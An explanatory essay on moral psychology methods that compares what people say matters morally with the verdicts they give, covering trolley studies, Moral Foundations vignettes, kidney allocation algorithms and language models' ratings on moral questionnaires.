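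A researcher mapping beliefs needs to know what people think, whether or not it is true. But if nine people in ten agree that a death counts against an act, and most of the rest weren't paying attention, their answers will reveal almost no differences in belief. The answers can still show that people who disagree about pushing the man agree that his death counts against it, and differ over how much. If a fifth of them thought the question asked whether the act was right or wrong, though, the results will show a disagreement about relevance that doesn't exist.

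Researchers can make this mistake less likely by asking whether a fact is "at least one moral reason" against the act, and by telling participants that they can agree whatever they think should be done. They should also include a consideration that hardly anyone would accept, such as the colour of the bystander's coat. Participants who say the colour counts against pushing him are probably agreeing out of habit.

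## Do the considerations people call relevant explain their judgements?

A person can consistently and sincerely agree that Ruth's promise counted against stopping, yet never take promises into account when judging anybody. Their relevance answers would then show what they like to think they care about, but not why they reach their verdicts. On the other hand, if we could work out people's verdicts from their relevance answers, we wouldn't need to ask for verdicts. The argument for asking both questions therefore depends on the answers being connected, but not so closely that one set makes the other redundant.

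### Four people and a train

The most direct way to look for a connection is to ask people to explain their verdicts. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, did this with about 5,000 visitors to their website, the Moral Sense Test. Two of their cases were versions of the switch and footbridge dilemmas, in which Denise turns the train and Frank shoves a large man in front of it. Of the people who read Denise's case first, 89% said turning the train was permissible. Only 11% of those who read Frank's case first said the same about shoving the man.

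Unlike Denise, Frank touches his victim, creates a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one, and has a plan that works only if the train hits the man. The last difference is the important one under the *principle of double effect*, which holds that causing harm for the greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the necessary means.

Hauser and colleagues wrote two more cases to isolate this difference. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where it will hit a heavy obstacle and slow down enough for the five to escape. In Ned's case the obstacle is a man. In Oscar's it is an object with a man standing in front of it. Only Ned's plan needs the man to be there. More people judged Oscar's act permissible than Ned's (72% against 56%).

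The researchers then asked people who had judged a pair of cases differently to explain why. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases, however silly, and claimed that the verdicts depended on it. Of the 597 people who approved of Denise but not Frank, they set aside 267 who left the answer blank or added an assumption to the story. Only 30% of the remaining 330 gave a sufficient explanation. The others said things like "It was a gut feeling", or called the death "inevitable" in one case without saying why, or defended Denise by counting lives and condemned Frank because killing is wrong.

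The Ned and Oscar cases were harder to study, because only 5.8% of people who saw both in one session judged them differently. So the researchers wrote to people who had seen just one case and sent them the other, about 20 weeks later on average. Of the 207 who replied, 68 had approved of Oscar and condemned Ned. The researchers set aside the explanations of 45 of these people, and three of the remaining 23 could name a difference between the cases.

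Hauser and colleagues inferred that the principle of double effect guides people's verdicts, but that most people can't consciously access it. They also found the same pattern of verdicts in every demographic group large enough to test. People who had studied moral philosophy were no more likely than others to judge the cases in a pair differently, which is surprising if verdicts come from learned principles. They were somewhat better at explaining their verdicts (41% gave a sufficient explanation for Denise and Frank, compared with 27% of the others).

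These figures may understate how many people can explain their judgements. The researchers set aside answers that relied on certain assumptions, such as that a man's body can't stop a train. The story rules this out, but anyone who believes it has an excellent reason to condemn Frank, because he would be killing a man for nothing. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people invent such assumptions because they can't explain their verdicts, and some probably do. But if all 267 discarded answers had been honest explanations, the share of people who could explain themselves would be 61%, which is an upper limit because some of those answers were blank.

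The follow-up on Ned and Oscar has a different problem. The researchers wrote only to people whose first answer fitted the principle, either condemning Ned or approving of Oscar. Nobody in this group could end up with the reverse pattern, approving of Ned and condemning Oscar, so we can't tell how many of the 68 had no principle to report because they had just changed their minds over 20 weeks.

### Stating a principle and recognising one

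Even if the dissociation is as large as Hauser and colleagues think, it wouldn't show that relevance answers are uninformative, because people answering a relevance question only have to say whether a given consideration counts, not come up with a principle themselves. Similarly, most English speakers can't explain why "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" doesn't, but many would agree that size comes before colour if someone suggested it.

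Many of the people who failed to explain their judgements had also named considerations that mattered to them. Someone who mentions five lives when defending Denise and the wrongness of killing when condemning Frank has given two pro tanto reasons, and both are present in both cases. But they couldn't say why the killing outweighs the five lives in one case and not in the other. To explain that, they would have to say what changes a consideration's weight, which is much harder than saying whether it counts at all.

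Hauser and colleagues anticipated the suggestion that people might pick out the right principle from a list. They replied that people might only be justifying a verdict they had already reached. Similarly, English speakers might accept a wrong explanation of why they say "big red bus" if it sounded plausible. The worry is reasonable, since *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) reports five studies in which people used general principles selectively to support conclusions they preferred.

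Asking about relevance first may change the verdict, but asking for the verdict first lets people choose considerations that fit it. Leaving a few weeks between the two questions would help with both problems.

How well people can explain their moral judgements also depends on the principle involved. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, tested three principles: that harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by failing to act, that harm used as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. When participants justified their verdicts, they generally appealed to the principles about action and contact but not to the one about means.

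Cushman and Young (2011) offer a possible reason. They found evidence that the difference between means and side effects influences moral judgement indirectly, by changing how people represent what happened in nonmoral terms. For example, people might think that Ned meant to kill the man and Oscar didn't. They could then condemn Ned for killing on purpose without thinking about means at all. These people might say it doesn't matter whether a death was a means to an end, but they would probably say it matters whether someone meant to kill. A researcher who asked only about means would wrongly conclude that they don't know what influences their judgements.

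Other researchers have measured people's general commitments and their verdicts separately, then compared them. *The role of moral commitments in moral judgment* (Lombrozo, 2009) reports an experiment with 336 participants in which the two were "systematically but imperfectly related". Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, found intervening in trolley cases more permissible than deontologists, who think some acts can be wrong even when they do the most good.

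*Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) found that agreement with rules against harm affected approval of harmful choices when participants evaluated each choice alone. When they evaluated two choices together, the total amount of harm influenced their approval, but the difference between doing harm and allowing it did not. Both researchers measured commitment to general principles, which is closer to statement agreement than to relevance. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that what people say about morality is unrelated to how they judge.

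### Everyday wrongs

Trolley cases involve few considerations and hardly resemble ordinary life. The Moral Foundations Vignettes cover much more, in 132 descriptions of 14 to 17 words that each begin "You see". In 116, somebody does something wrong, such as taking a shortcut in a marathon or eating pizza off a dead body in a morgue. The other 16 describe acts that are merely odd, like drinking a whole cup of coffee with a spoon. The developers avoided overtly political content and tried to have each wrong act violate only one moral foundation. They added liberty, which covers bullying and coercion, to the usual five foundations.

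To check the vignettes, the developers had about 30 people rate how wrong each act was and then choose the main reason it was wrong from a list of six, or answer that it wasn't wrong. This is close to asking for both a verdict and a relevance judgement about the same case. The developers kept a vignette only if at least 60% of people chose the intended reason and fewer than 20% chose any other one. That makes sense for building a set of clear examples, but it removed the acts that people condemn for different reasons, where a relevance question would have been most useful. Asking only for the main reason also leaves out any other reasons a person had.

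In a second study, 416 people rated all the vignettes and filled in the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. The table shows how closely their verdicts followed their questionnaire scores.

| Wrongness ratings for | Correlation with the matching score | Highest correlation with another score |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional harm | .50 (care) | .45 (fairness) |
| Physical harm | .51 (care) | .44 (fairness) |
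| Cheating and unfairness | .40 (fairness) | .32 (care) |
| Disloyalty | .56 (loyalty) | .47 (authority) |
| Disrespect for authority | .51 (authority) | .50 (loyalty) |
| Impurity | .58 (purity) | .50 (loyalty and authority) |

The matching score was the best predictor every time, though only by a tiny margin for authority. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in verdicts associated with the matching score, which ranges from 16% for unfairness to 34% for impurity. Someone who knew only your questionnaire scores could guess better than chance which acts you would condemn most, but would often be wrong.

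The argument for asking both questions depends on roughly this result, but the developers used questionnaire scores that combine relevance ratings with agreement with statements, so the table doesn't show how well relevance ratings alone would explain judgements. Unreliable items and method effects also make the size of the connection uncertain.

### Do liberals and conservatives judge as differently as they say?

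Blumenau and Lauderdale used the vignettes to test the questionnaire's best-known finding, that liberals and conservatives have different moral priorities. They point out that asking people to reflect on their own moral thinking is an odd way to test moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements come from quick intuitions. When asked to reflect, liberals and conservatives may choose the principles that best support their politics, even if they react to actual misdeeds in much the same way.

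In February 2022, 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States each saw six pairs of vignettes and said which act was "more wrong", or that the two were about the same. The 74 vignettes all concerned the original five foundations. In a second survey, 2,321 Americans compared pairs of items from the questionnaire. Half said which of two considerations was more relevant to their moral thinking, and half said which of two statements they agreed with more.

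A statistical model turned these choices into a severity score for each act. Ignoring ties, it works like this:

chance of choosing act A as worse = 1 / (1 + e^−(severity of A − severity of B))

If two acts are equally severe, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point more severe, and to 95% if A is three points more severe. The researchers then estimated the scores separately for people on the left and the right, and checked how well the two sets of scores matched.

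Left and right judged the vignettes very similarly, with correlations of .94 in Britain and .91 in the United States. For the questionnaire items, the correlation was only .37. Between strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States, it was .05 on the items, so knowing one group's priorities would hardly help to predict the other's, but .82 on the vignettes. The gap between principles and verdicts was clearest for purity, which liberals ranked low when comparing abstract items, even though they judged degrading acts about as harshly as conservatives did.

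Some of this contrast arises because the vignettes varied far more in severity than the questionnaire items. Suppose each side's score for an act is the sum of a part that both sides share and a part of its own, and the separate parts each have a variance of 1. If the shared part has a variance of 9, the two sides will correlate at .9. If it has a variance of only 0.6, they will correlate at about .38, although they disagree by as much as before. But range can't explain all of the contrast, because the political differences were also smaller in the vignettes for every foundation except loyalty.

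Subject matter could explain more of it, since the vignettes avoid politics while some questionnaire statements are about governments and inherited wealth. Blumenau and Lauderdale defend leaving politics out on the grounds that answers about a political issue like abortion may reflect what people have picked up from their party rather than a moral intuition. That is a good reason to exclude such issues from a study of intuitions, but without them the study can't show how much liberals and conservatives agree about the acts they argue over.

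Both halves of the questionnaire are abstract, so the experiment mainly compares general questions with specific ones and doesn't show that relevance answers in particular are misleading. If the researchers had asked whether the dead person's dignity counted against eating the pizza, liberals and conservatives might have agreed about that too.

### Agreeing that harm matters, disagreeing about what is harmful

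Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, argues that psychologists have failed to distinguish which acts people regard as moral violations from what people think moral violations are like. He expected people to disagree about the first and largely agree about the second.

In his first study, 251 Americans read 25 short descriptions of bad behaviour, five for each foundation. They rated how wrong each act was and said whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone had agreed to allow it. They also filled in the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. This table compares his results with those from the second study of the vignettes. The figures are correlations with conservatism, so a positive number means conservatives scored higher or judged more harshly.

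| Foundation | Vignettes study: questionnaire | Vignettes study: verdicts | Landy: questionnaire | Landy: verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −.16 | −.05 (emotional), −.20 (physical) | −.10 | −.08 |
| Fairness | −.25 | −.01 | −.22 | +.15 |
| Loyalty | +.22 | +.12 | +.34 | +.24 |
| Authority | +.20 | +.11 | +.34 | +.27 |
| Purity | +.21 | +.23 | +.37 | +.23 |

Fairness is the exception. Conservatives had lower fairness scores on the questionnaire in both studies, but they did not judge unfair acts more leniently, and in Landy's study they judged them slightly more harshly. That difference disappeared when he asked about wrongness again in another sample. Blumenau and Lauderdale also found almost no political difference in fairness judgements. The most likely reason is that the vignettes are mostly about cheating, which nearly everyone dislikes, while the questionnaire also covers equality,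 on which left and right disagree.

The studies conflict on purity. Conservatives judged impure acts more harshly in both studies in the table, but Blumenau and Lauderdale found no difference. They attribute the conflict to the design of the surveys and the people who took them. The vignettes study used a sample aged 18 to 40 that wasn't representative of the country, and participants rated one act at a time instead of comparing two.

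Landy's next two studies added a question about harm. In the third study, 252 people said whether each act had bad effects "built in" or whether any bad effects depended on something else. The more conservative they were, the more they tended to see built-in harm in disloyal acts (.16) and impure ones (.21). The result for disrespect towards authority was similar but weaker (.11) and not statistically significant. Conservatives were also more likely to say that all three kinds of act would be wrong even in a country that allowed them. Landy concludes that people on both sides of politics have much the same idea of what a moral violation is like, but apply it to different acts.

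If he is right, people can give the same relevance answers but reach different verdicts, even when they all report their beliefs accurately. Two people might both rate harm as extremely relevant, but one thinks that privately calling your boss an idiot harms him, and the other thinks it harms nobody. To understand why they disagree, a researcher would also have to ask each of them whether the act harms anyone.

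Landy didn't directly measure whether individuals share this idea of what makes something a moral violation. He infers that they do because ratings of wrongness, harm and wrongness elsewhere all rise with conservatism. Wrongness and built-in harm correlated at only .32 on average, so people must often have called an act wrong without seeing much built-in harm in it. Some may also have decided that an act was wrong and then looked for the harm. All his participants were in the United States, and he notes that Westerners may be especially inclined to justify moral judgements by mentioning harm.

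### When the answers don't match

A woman might say that purity is not at all relevant to right and wrong, then call the morgue worker's lunch extremely wrong. A researcher should check why she objects before concluding that she is inconsistent. She may be thinking of the dead person's family, in which case her answers are consistent and only the vignette's label is wrong. If she says she objects because the act is disgusting and degrading, the mismatch has at least three possible explanations.

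She may not know herself very well. Perhaps purity has always influenced her verdicts, but she associates the word with sermons about chastity and doesn't think of herself as someone who values it. Her verdict would then be a better guide to what she cares about than her relevance rating.

Or purity may matter to her in some situations and not in others. She might care about it when someone handles a corpse but not when consenting adults have sex, so no single rating could describe her view. There is some evidence that general answers hide such differences. For example, *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* (2018) rewrote questionnaire items and vignettes to be about liberals or conservatives, and found that the influence of people's own ideology depended on which group they were judging. The researcher could test this explanation by asking the woman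 how much purity matters in several specific cases and checking whether her answers vary with her verdicts.

The third possibility is that her verdict is the mistake. She may have felt sick and clicked "extremely wrong", but would take it back after a minute's thought. Asking her again a few weeks later would show whether the verdict lasts. The researcher could also show her both answers and ask which one she wants to change, but people often make their answers more consistent when they see them together. Separate groups' judgements of Ned and Oscar differed by 16 points, yet hardly anyone who saw both cases in one session judged them differently. In Lombrozo's experiment, only the consequentialists moderated their verdicts when the cases appeared side by side. If the woman withdraws her verdict, she may be correcting an error or just trying to look consistent.

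The choice between these explanations matters most when somebody plans to act on the answers, for example by using a survey to set rules for who gets a donated kidney. Whoever designs the rules should rely on people's verdicts if people misjudge their own values, but give more weight to what they say matters if their verdicts are hasty. If a consideration counts in some cases but not others, a rule that gives it the same weight in every case will be wrong, whether it is based on people's verdicts or on what they say matters.

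## How are both questions used to design a rule for a machine?

There aren't enough donated kidneys for everyone who needs one, so hospitals need rules about who goes first. Some patients have a relative who is willing to donate but has an incompatible blood type. A *kidney exchange* lets two or more such pairs swap, so that each patient gets a kidney from another patient's donor. With many pairs, there are too many possible swaps for a person to check, so several countries use algorithms to choose among them. Somebody has to decide whether the algorithm should give some patients priority.

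Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to get these priorities from the public. They first asked people which attributes of patients should count, which is a relevance question. Then they asked other people to choose between pairs of patients. They used the choices to estimate a score for each kind of patient, and put the scores into an exchange algorithm.

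### Which attributes ought to count?

The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person named four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped anything that the main US exchange already considered, such as medical compatibility. These were the five categories that people most often said ought to count:

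| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health people can control (diet, drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems (cancer) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

Because the question was open-ended, the totals partly measure which factors came to mind. Only nine people said a criminal record should count, but the researchers suggest that perhaps 30 would have agreed if asked directly. The instructions included age as an example, which probably raised its total.

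### From choices to scores

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three attributes and gave each one two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people said who should get the kidney in each of the 28 pairs.

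To turn the 8,092 choices into scores, the researchers used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each kind of patient a score *p*:

chance of choosing patient A over patient B = *p*A / (*p*A + *p*B)

This is the same formula that Blumenau and Lauderdale used to compare misdeeds, except that their severity scores correspond to the logarithm of *p*.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
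| 30 | rare | no | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | no | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | no | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | no | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | in remission | 0.003 |

Suppose two 30-year-olds need the same kidney. One rarely drank but has had skin cancer, and the other drank heavily but has no other illness. The chance of choosing the first is 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 70%.

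The scores don't measure how much more important it is to save one patient than another. The top score is more than four times the second, but that only means people would choose the top patient over the second about 81% of the time. They might favor one patient just as often if they thought the difference between the two was small but obvious.

### What changed in the exchange?

Nobody in the survey had compared, say, one young patient with two old ones. The researchers therefore thought it would be wrong to use the scores for such decisions, and used them only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. Then, among the sets of swaps that help that many patients, it picks the one with the highest total score.

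For example, two patients might each have blood type B and a donor of type A, while a third has type A and a donor of type B. Only one of the first two can swap with the third, and the choice is based on their scores.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each algorithm. Both matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm gave all eight kinds of patient roughly the same chance of a match, but the algorithm that used the scores matched patients of the top kind nearly twice as often as patients of the bottom kind. Almost all of the change affected hard-to-match pairs, such as those whose patient has blood type O.

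When the researchers replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results were much the same. A rule that only breaks ties may therefore need little more than a correct ranking, although a rule that weighed one patient against two would need more. Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and don't recommend using these scores for real patients.

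### Why ask about relevance first?

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) explains the reasoning behind this procedure. Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on the kidney exchange study. The paper describes a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a program that could show such a surgeon what he would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and unbiased.

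A computer that learned this from people's judgements alone would need an enormous number of them, because any word in the description of a case might matter. It also couldn't give a patient who lost out a reason they could understand. If people first say which attributes are relevant, the computer has less to search through, and its model uses categories that people recognise as reasons.

Asking what should *not* count has a different purpose, which is to find influences to remove. Most people in the team's surveys said that race, gender, religion and wealth shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, but such things can still influence their choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that removing these influences doesn't impose an outside standard on anyone, because the people themselves reject them.

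But they would learn the weights from choices between patients rather than from relevance answers because, in their view, people seem to be better at saying which attributes matter than how much each should count in a conflict. Each question is then used for something the other is poorly suited to, which is a more specific reason to ask both than that two answers give a fuller picture.

### Would people choose the same patient tomorrow?

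The 70% in the worked example could mean that 70% of people would always choose the light drinker, or that everyone would choose the light drinker 70% of the time. A survey can't distinguish between these if each person answers each question only once.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make kidney decisions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with their positions on the screen shuffled. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for the three hard pairs. Only five people never changed their choice on any pair.

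For one hard pair of patients, 53% of all answers favoured the first patient, yet people made their own usual choice 86% of the time. The near-even split therefore came mostly from people disagreeing with each other rather than from individuals changing their answers.

The switching probably wasn't due to haste, since people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Switching was more common when a person's own estimated weights gave the two patients similar totals. This makes the weights harder to learn, because close choices are the most informative. Everyone prefers the healthy young patient who rarely drinks to the sick old one who drinks heavily, so that choice shows very little about how anyone trades age against drinking.

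Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This gap somewhat understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used data from all their sessions. Even an imaginary respondent who followed a fixed rule reached only 89% agreement between sessions. The researchers recommend repeating the questions when the stakes are high and the choices are likely to be difficult.

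### Do people use fixed weights?

Even stable choices might not come from adding up weights. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. They asked which attributes should and shouldn't count, then presented three pairs of patients and asked participants to explain their choices. The first pair was tailored to each participant and involved a conflict between two attributes they had called relevant.

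Half of the participants used thresholds or something similar. One treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, because the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. A model with a fixed weight per child would count the second child as much as the first. Others ignored small differences, or thought children mattered only if they were young. Some compared patients first on the attribute they considered most important, and looked at the next one only if the patients were close on the first.

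People also cared about the same attribute for different reasons. Some cared about time on the waiting list because it suggested urgency, some because of what the patient had already suffered, and some because they thought those who had waited longest should go first. All of them would say waiting time is relevant, but they might disagree about a patient who had waited for years and was still fairly well.

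Most participants said that weighting attributes described their approach well, but they couldn't give exact weights. This fits Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's view that people know what matters better than they know how much it matters. They also doubt that moral considerations have simple weights. For example, having children might count in a person's favour, but might stop doing so if that person is convicted of child abuse.

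Freedman and colleagues' scores are a small test of this. Cancer divides a patient's score by 4.2 for young people who rarely drank and by 2.9 for young people who drank heavily, whereas a fixed weight would divide every patient's score by the same number. But the scores pool 289 people, so this difference could appear even if each person used fixed weights, as long as the weights differed from person to person.

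Fixed weights did better in a newer study of heart transplants. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people to choose between patients confuses means with ends. Someone may pick a 30-year-old because they want each organ to provide as many years of life as possible, and an algorithm might achieve that better than a rule favouring the young. So they asked 26 people to compare results for the whole system, such as the years of life gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list.

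After about 40 comparisons per person, a weighted sum correctly predicted 76% of participants' answers to ten new comparisons each. For the thirteen participants who had also explained their choices in writing, the weighted sum correctly predicted 82% of answers, and the best of the language models given their answers and explanations predicted 79%.

A weighted sum can evidently predict choices fairly well even if it describes poorly how people think. That may be enough for breaking ties, but not for telling a patient why somebody else got the organ. The study also didn't test the sum against a model with thresholds. The researchers chose the six outcomes with clinical experts, so participants never said whether all six should count.

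### Could language models replace the public?

Surveys are slow, so a designer might ask language models instead. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) presented 19 model versions with cases in which one of two kidney patients had a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the habit almost exactly as people had in an earlier study (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). But most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose to allocate it at random and rated it unfair to use the habit against anyone.

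Holding someone responsible is different from thinking that responsibility should affect who gets treatment, so the models' answers weren't inconsistent. They would still lead to a different rule from the one the public would choose. The models' preference for chance may also depend on which models and cases are tested, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that language models rarely chose to flip a coin.

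### When choices depend on something people reject

People might say religion shouldn't count, but favour patients of one religion when the descriptions mention it. Freedman and colleagues' study couldn't have revealed this conflict, because the pairs showed only attributes that people had accepted, and different people answered the two surveys.

The designer could leave religion out of the descriptions. People then can't respond to it directly, but they may still respond to something associated with it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of postal codes, which correlate with race and wealth.

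Removing religion from the computer's data, but not from what people see, can fail in the same way. Imagine that people see both religion and district, give patients of one religion 3 extra points, and don't care about district. If 80% of patients in the north have that religion and 20% in the south do, a model given only district will preserve the prejudice by giving northerners 3 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 1.8, more points than southerners. To remove the prejudice, the system may need to record religion. A model given both can assign the 3 points to religion and none to district, and the designer can then set the weight for religion to zero.

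Sometimes the answer to the relevance question should change. One of Keswani and colleagues' participants had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but hesitated over a pair of patients because more hours seemed to mean a better quality of life. Removing working hours from the rule would also remove something this person cares about. It would be better to describe quality of life directly and see whether working hours still affect the choice. If they do, the designer could ask whether the person wants to keep or reject that influence.

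For race or religion, a designer has good reason to follow the relevance answers, because nearly everyone gives the same one and there are independent objections to discrimination. Dependents and criminal records are harder because the public disagrees about whether they should count, so leaving them out imposes one group's standard on the other. A designer could instead correct each person's choices using that person's own relevance answers before combining the results. The weight on dependents would then be set to zero only for people who don't think dependents matter. To do this, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions.

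## What do language models answer when both are asked on rating scales?

Researchers can easily put both questions to the same language model. They can ask each question hundreds of times, starting a fresh conversation each time so that earlier answers have no influence. Even so, we know very little about how a model's relevance ratings compare with its judgements. Some researchers collect only judgements. Others use the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, which has both relevance items and statements to agree or disagree with, but they add the scores from the two halves together.

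### How does a model fill in a questionnaire?

In an early study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the 30-item questionnaire to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, all long out of date. Each prompt explained the task, listed the permitted ratings from 0 to 5, and showed an example item with a rating already filled in. Because a model might copy the example, the researchers varied its rating. They asked every question 50 times, repeating the instructions each time, and kept the most common answer. They then scored the answers with the ordinary key, which pools the two halves of the questionnaire.

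A model's distance from a group of people is the sum of the gaps between the model's score and the group's average on each of the five foundations. A model that is off by 0.5 on two foundations and by 0.1 on the other three has a distance of 1.3. The GPT-3 version DaVinci2 was 1.23 from the average conservative in Graham and colleagues' 2009 data and 4.03 from the average liberal. Four of the five models were closest to one of the conservative groups.

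This doesn't show that the models had conservative values. DaVinci2's scores were fairly even across the five foundations, as conservatives' scores are, but so would be the scores of a respondent who answered 3 or 4 to everything regardless of content. Abdulhai and colleagues mention another possibility, that GPT-3's training text included completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives.

They therefore tested whether the scores were related to the model's behaviour in a conversation about donating to the charity Save the Children. The average donation was $88 when the prompt included "You do not like to cause harm", which they had chosen because it raised the care score, and $145 when it included "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", which raised the loyalty score. So a prompt can change both the scores and the donations, but the scores may not explain the donations, because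 someone willing to die for their country sounds generous whatever their questionnaire answers. Oddly, DaVinci2 looked conservative and gave $93 with no added prompt, but gave $24 when told that it was conservative.

### Were the models hypocrites?

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's questionnaire answers with their ratings of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. (Gemini Pro and Llama 2 didn't produce valid results.) Both models were reasonably consistent within each instrument, but the abstract values in their questionnaire answers conflicted with their verdicts on the vignettes. The researchers called this "hypocrisy".

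That seems too strong, because a hypocrite usually breaks the rules they preach, and these models were only judging what other people had done. It is also hard to test whether a model's scores predict its verdicts as people's do, because prediction depends on how much the answers vary. People differ a lot in how much they care about purity, so their scores can help predict their verdicts, but repeated runs of one model may differ mostly by chance. If a model always gives care a very high score and always condemns cruelty, apart from small random variation, its answers are consistent, but its care scores would explain none of the variation in its verdicts.

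Nunes and colleagues also pooled the two halves of the questionnaire in their main analysis and put the separate results in a supplement. The main results therefore don't show whether the relevance ratings, the responses to the statements or both failed to match the verdicts.

### Verdicts from 21 models

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used the vignettes without any relevance items. Twenty-one models from six companies each rated 116 acts from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Some companies let researchers see how likely a model was to give each answer, and for those models Kirgis averaged the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model with a 70% chance of answering 3, a 20% chance of answering 4 and a 10% chance of answering 2 would score 3.1. For the other models, Kirgis averaged ten answers.

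The models generally ranked the kinds of wrongdoing much as people had. They were harsher on cruelty, unfairness and coercion, and more lenient on disloyalty, disrespect and impurity. Models from the same company were usually similar, and for almost every company the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis describes the human sample as nationally representative, but it covered only Americans aged 18 to 40, so some of that gap could be specific to young Americans. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) also used vignettes, on six platforms, and found mostly stable profiles within and across models.

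The widest gap between models and people was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. In one of the loyalty vignettes, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value. If so, a model might count the employee's disloyalty against him but give his honesty more weight. Or it might give loyalty to a company no weight at all. A relevance question would help distinguish these two explanations, as it would for Ana and Ben, whose reasons for giving the same verdict on Ruth differed in the same way.

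### Same character, different motives

Some researchers have asked models for an overall evaluation and for ratings of factors that may underlie it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and how far the physician acted from duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and a competitive wish to harm a colleague. Five models answered the same questions on the same six-point scales while playing the part of people with similar demographics.

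The models' average character ratings for the four versions of the story correlated at .90 to .95 with those of the smaller group. These correlations are high, but each is based on only four points. Llama 3.1's correlation was .92 even though it gave almost identical ratings to the physician who stayed silent (4.09) and the one who went to the newspaper (4.08).

The table shows how much each rating changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

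| | People (125) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Harming a colleague | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

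People and models both rated reporting fraud as showing better character and a stronger sense of duty than not reporting it. But people rated whistleblowers as no more eager to help others, and as more likely to want to hurt a colleague. All five models rated whistleblowers as more eager to help, and three rated them as less likely to want to hurt a colleague. A researcher who looked only at the character ratings would have missed these differences.

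A motive rating records whether the physician seemed hostile, not whether hostility counts against a person. Wu and Dreher estimated this relevance indirectly, by checking how character ratings changed as hostility ratings rose. For people, each extra point of hostility went with a drop of 0.13 to 0.15 points in character. For the models, the change ranged from a drop of 0.07 to a rise of 0.01, and in four of the five the link was significantly weaker than in people.

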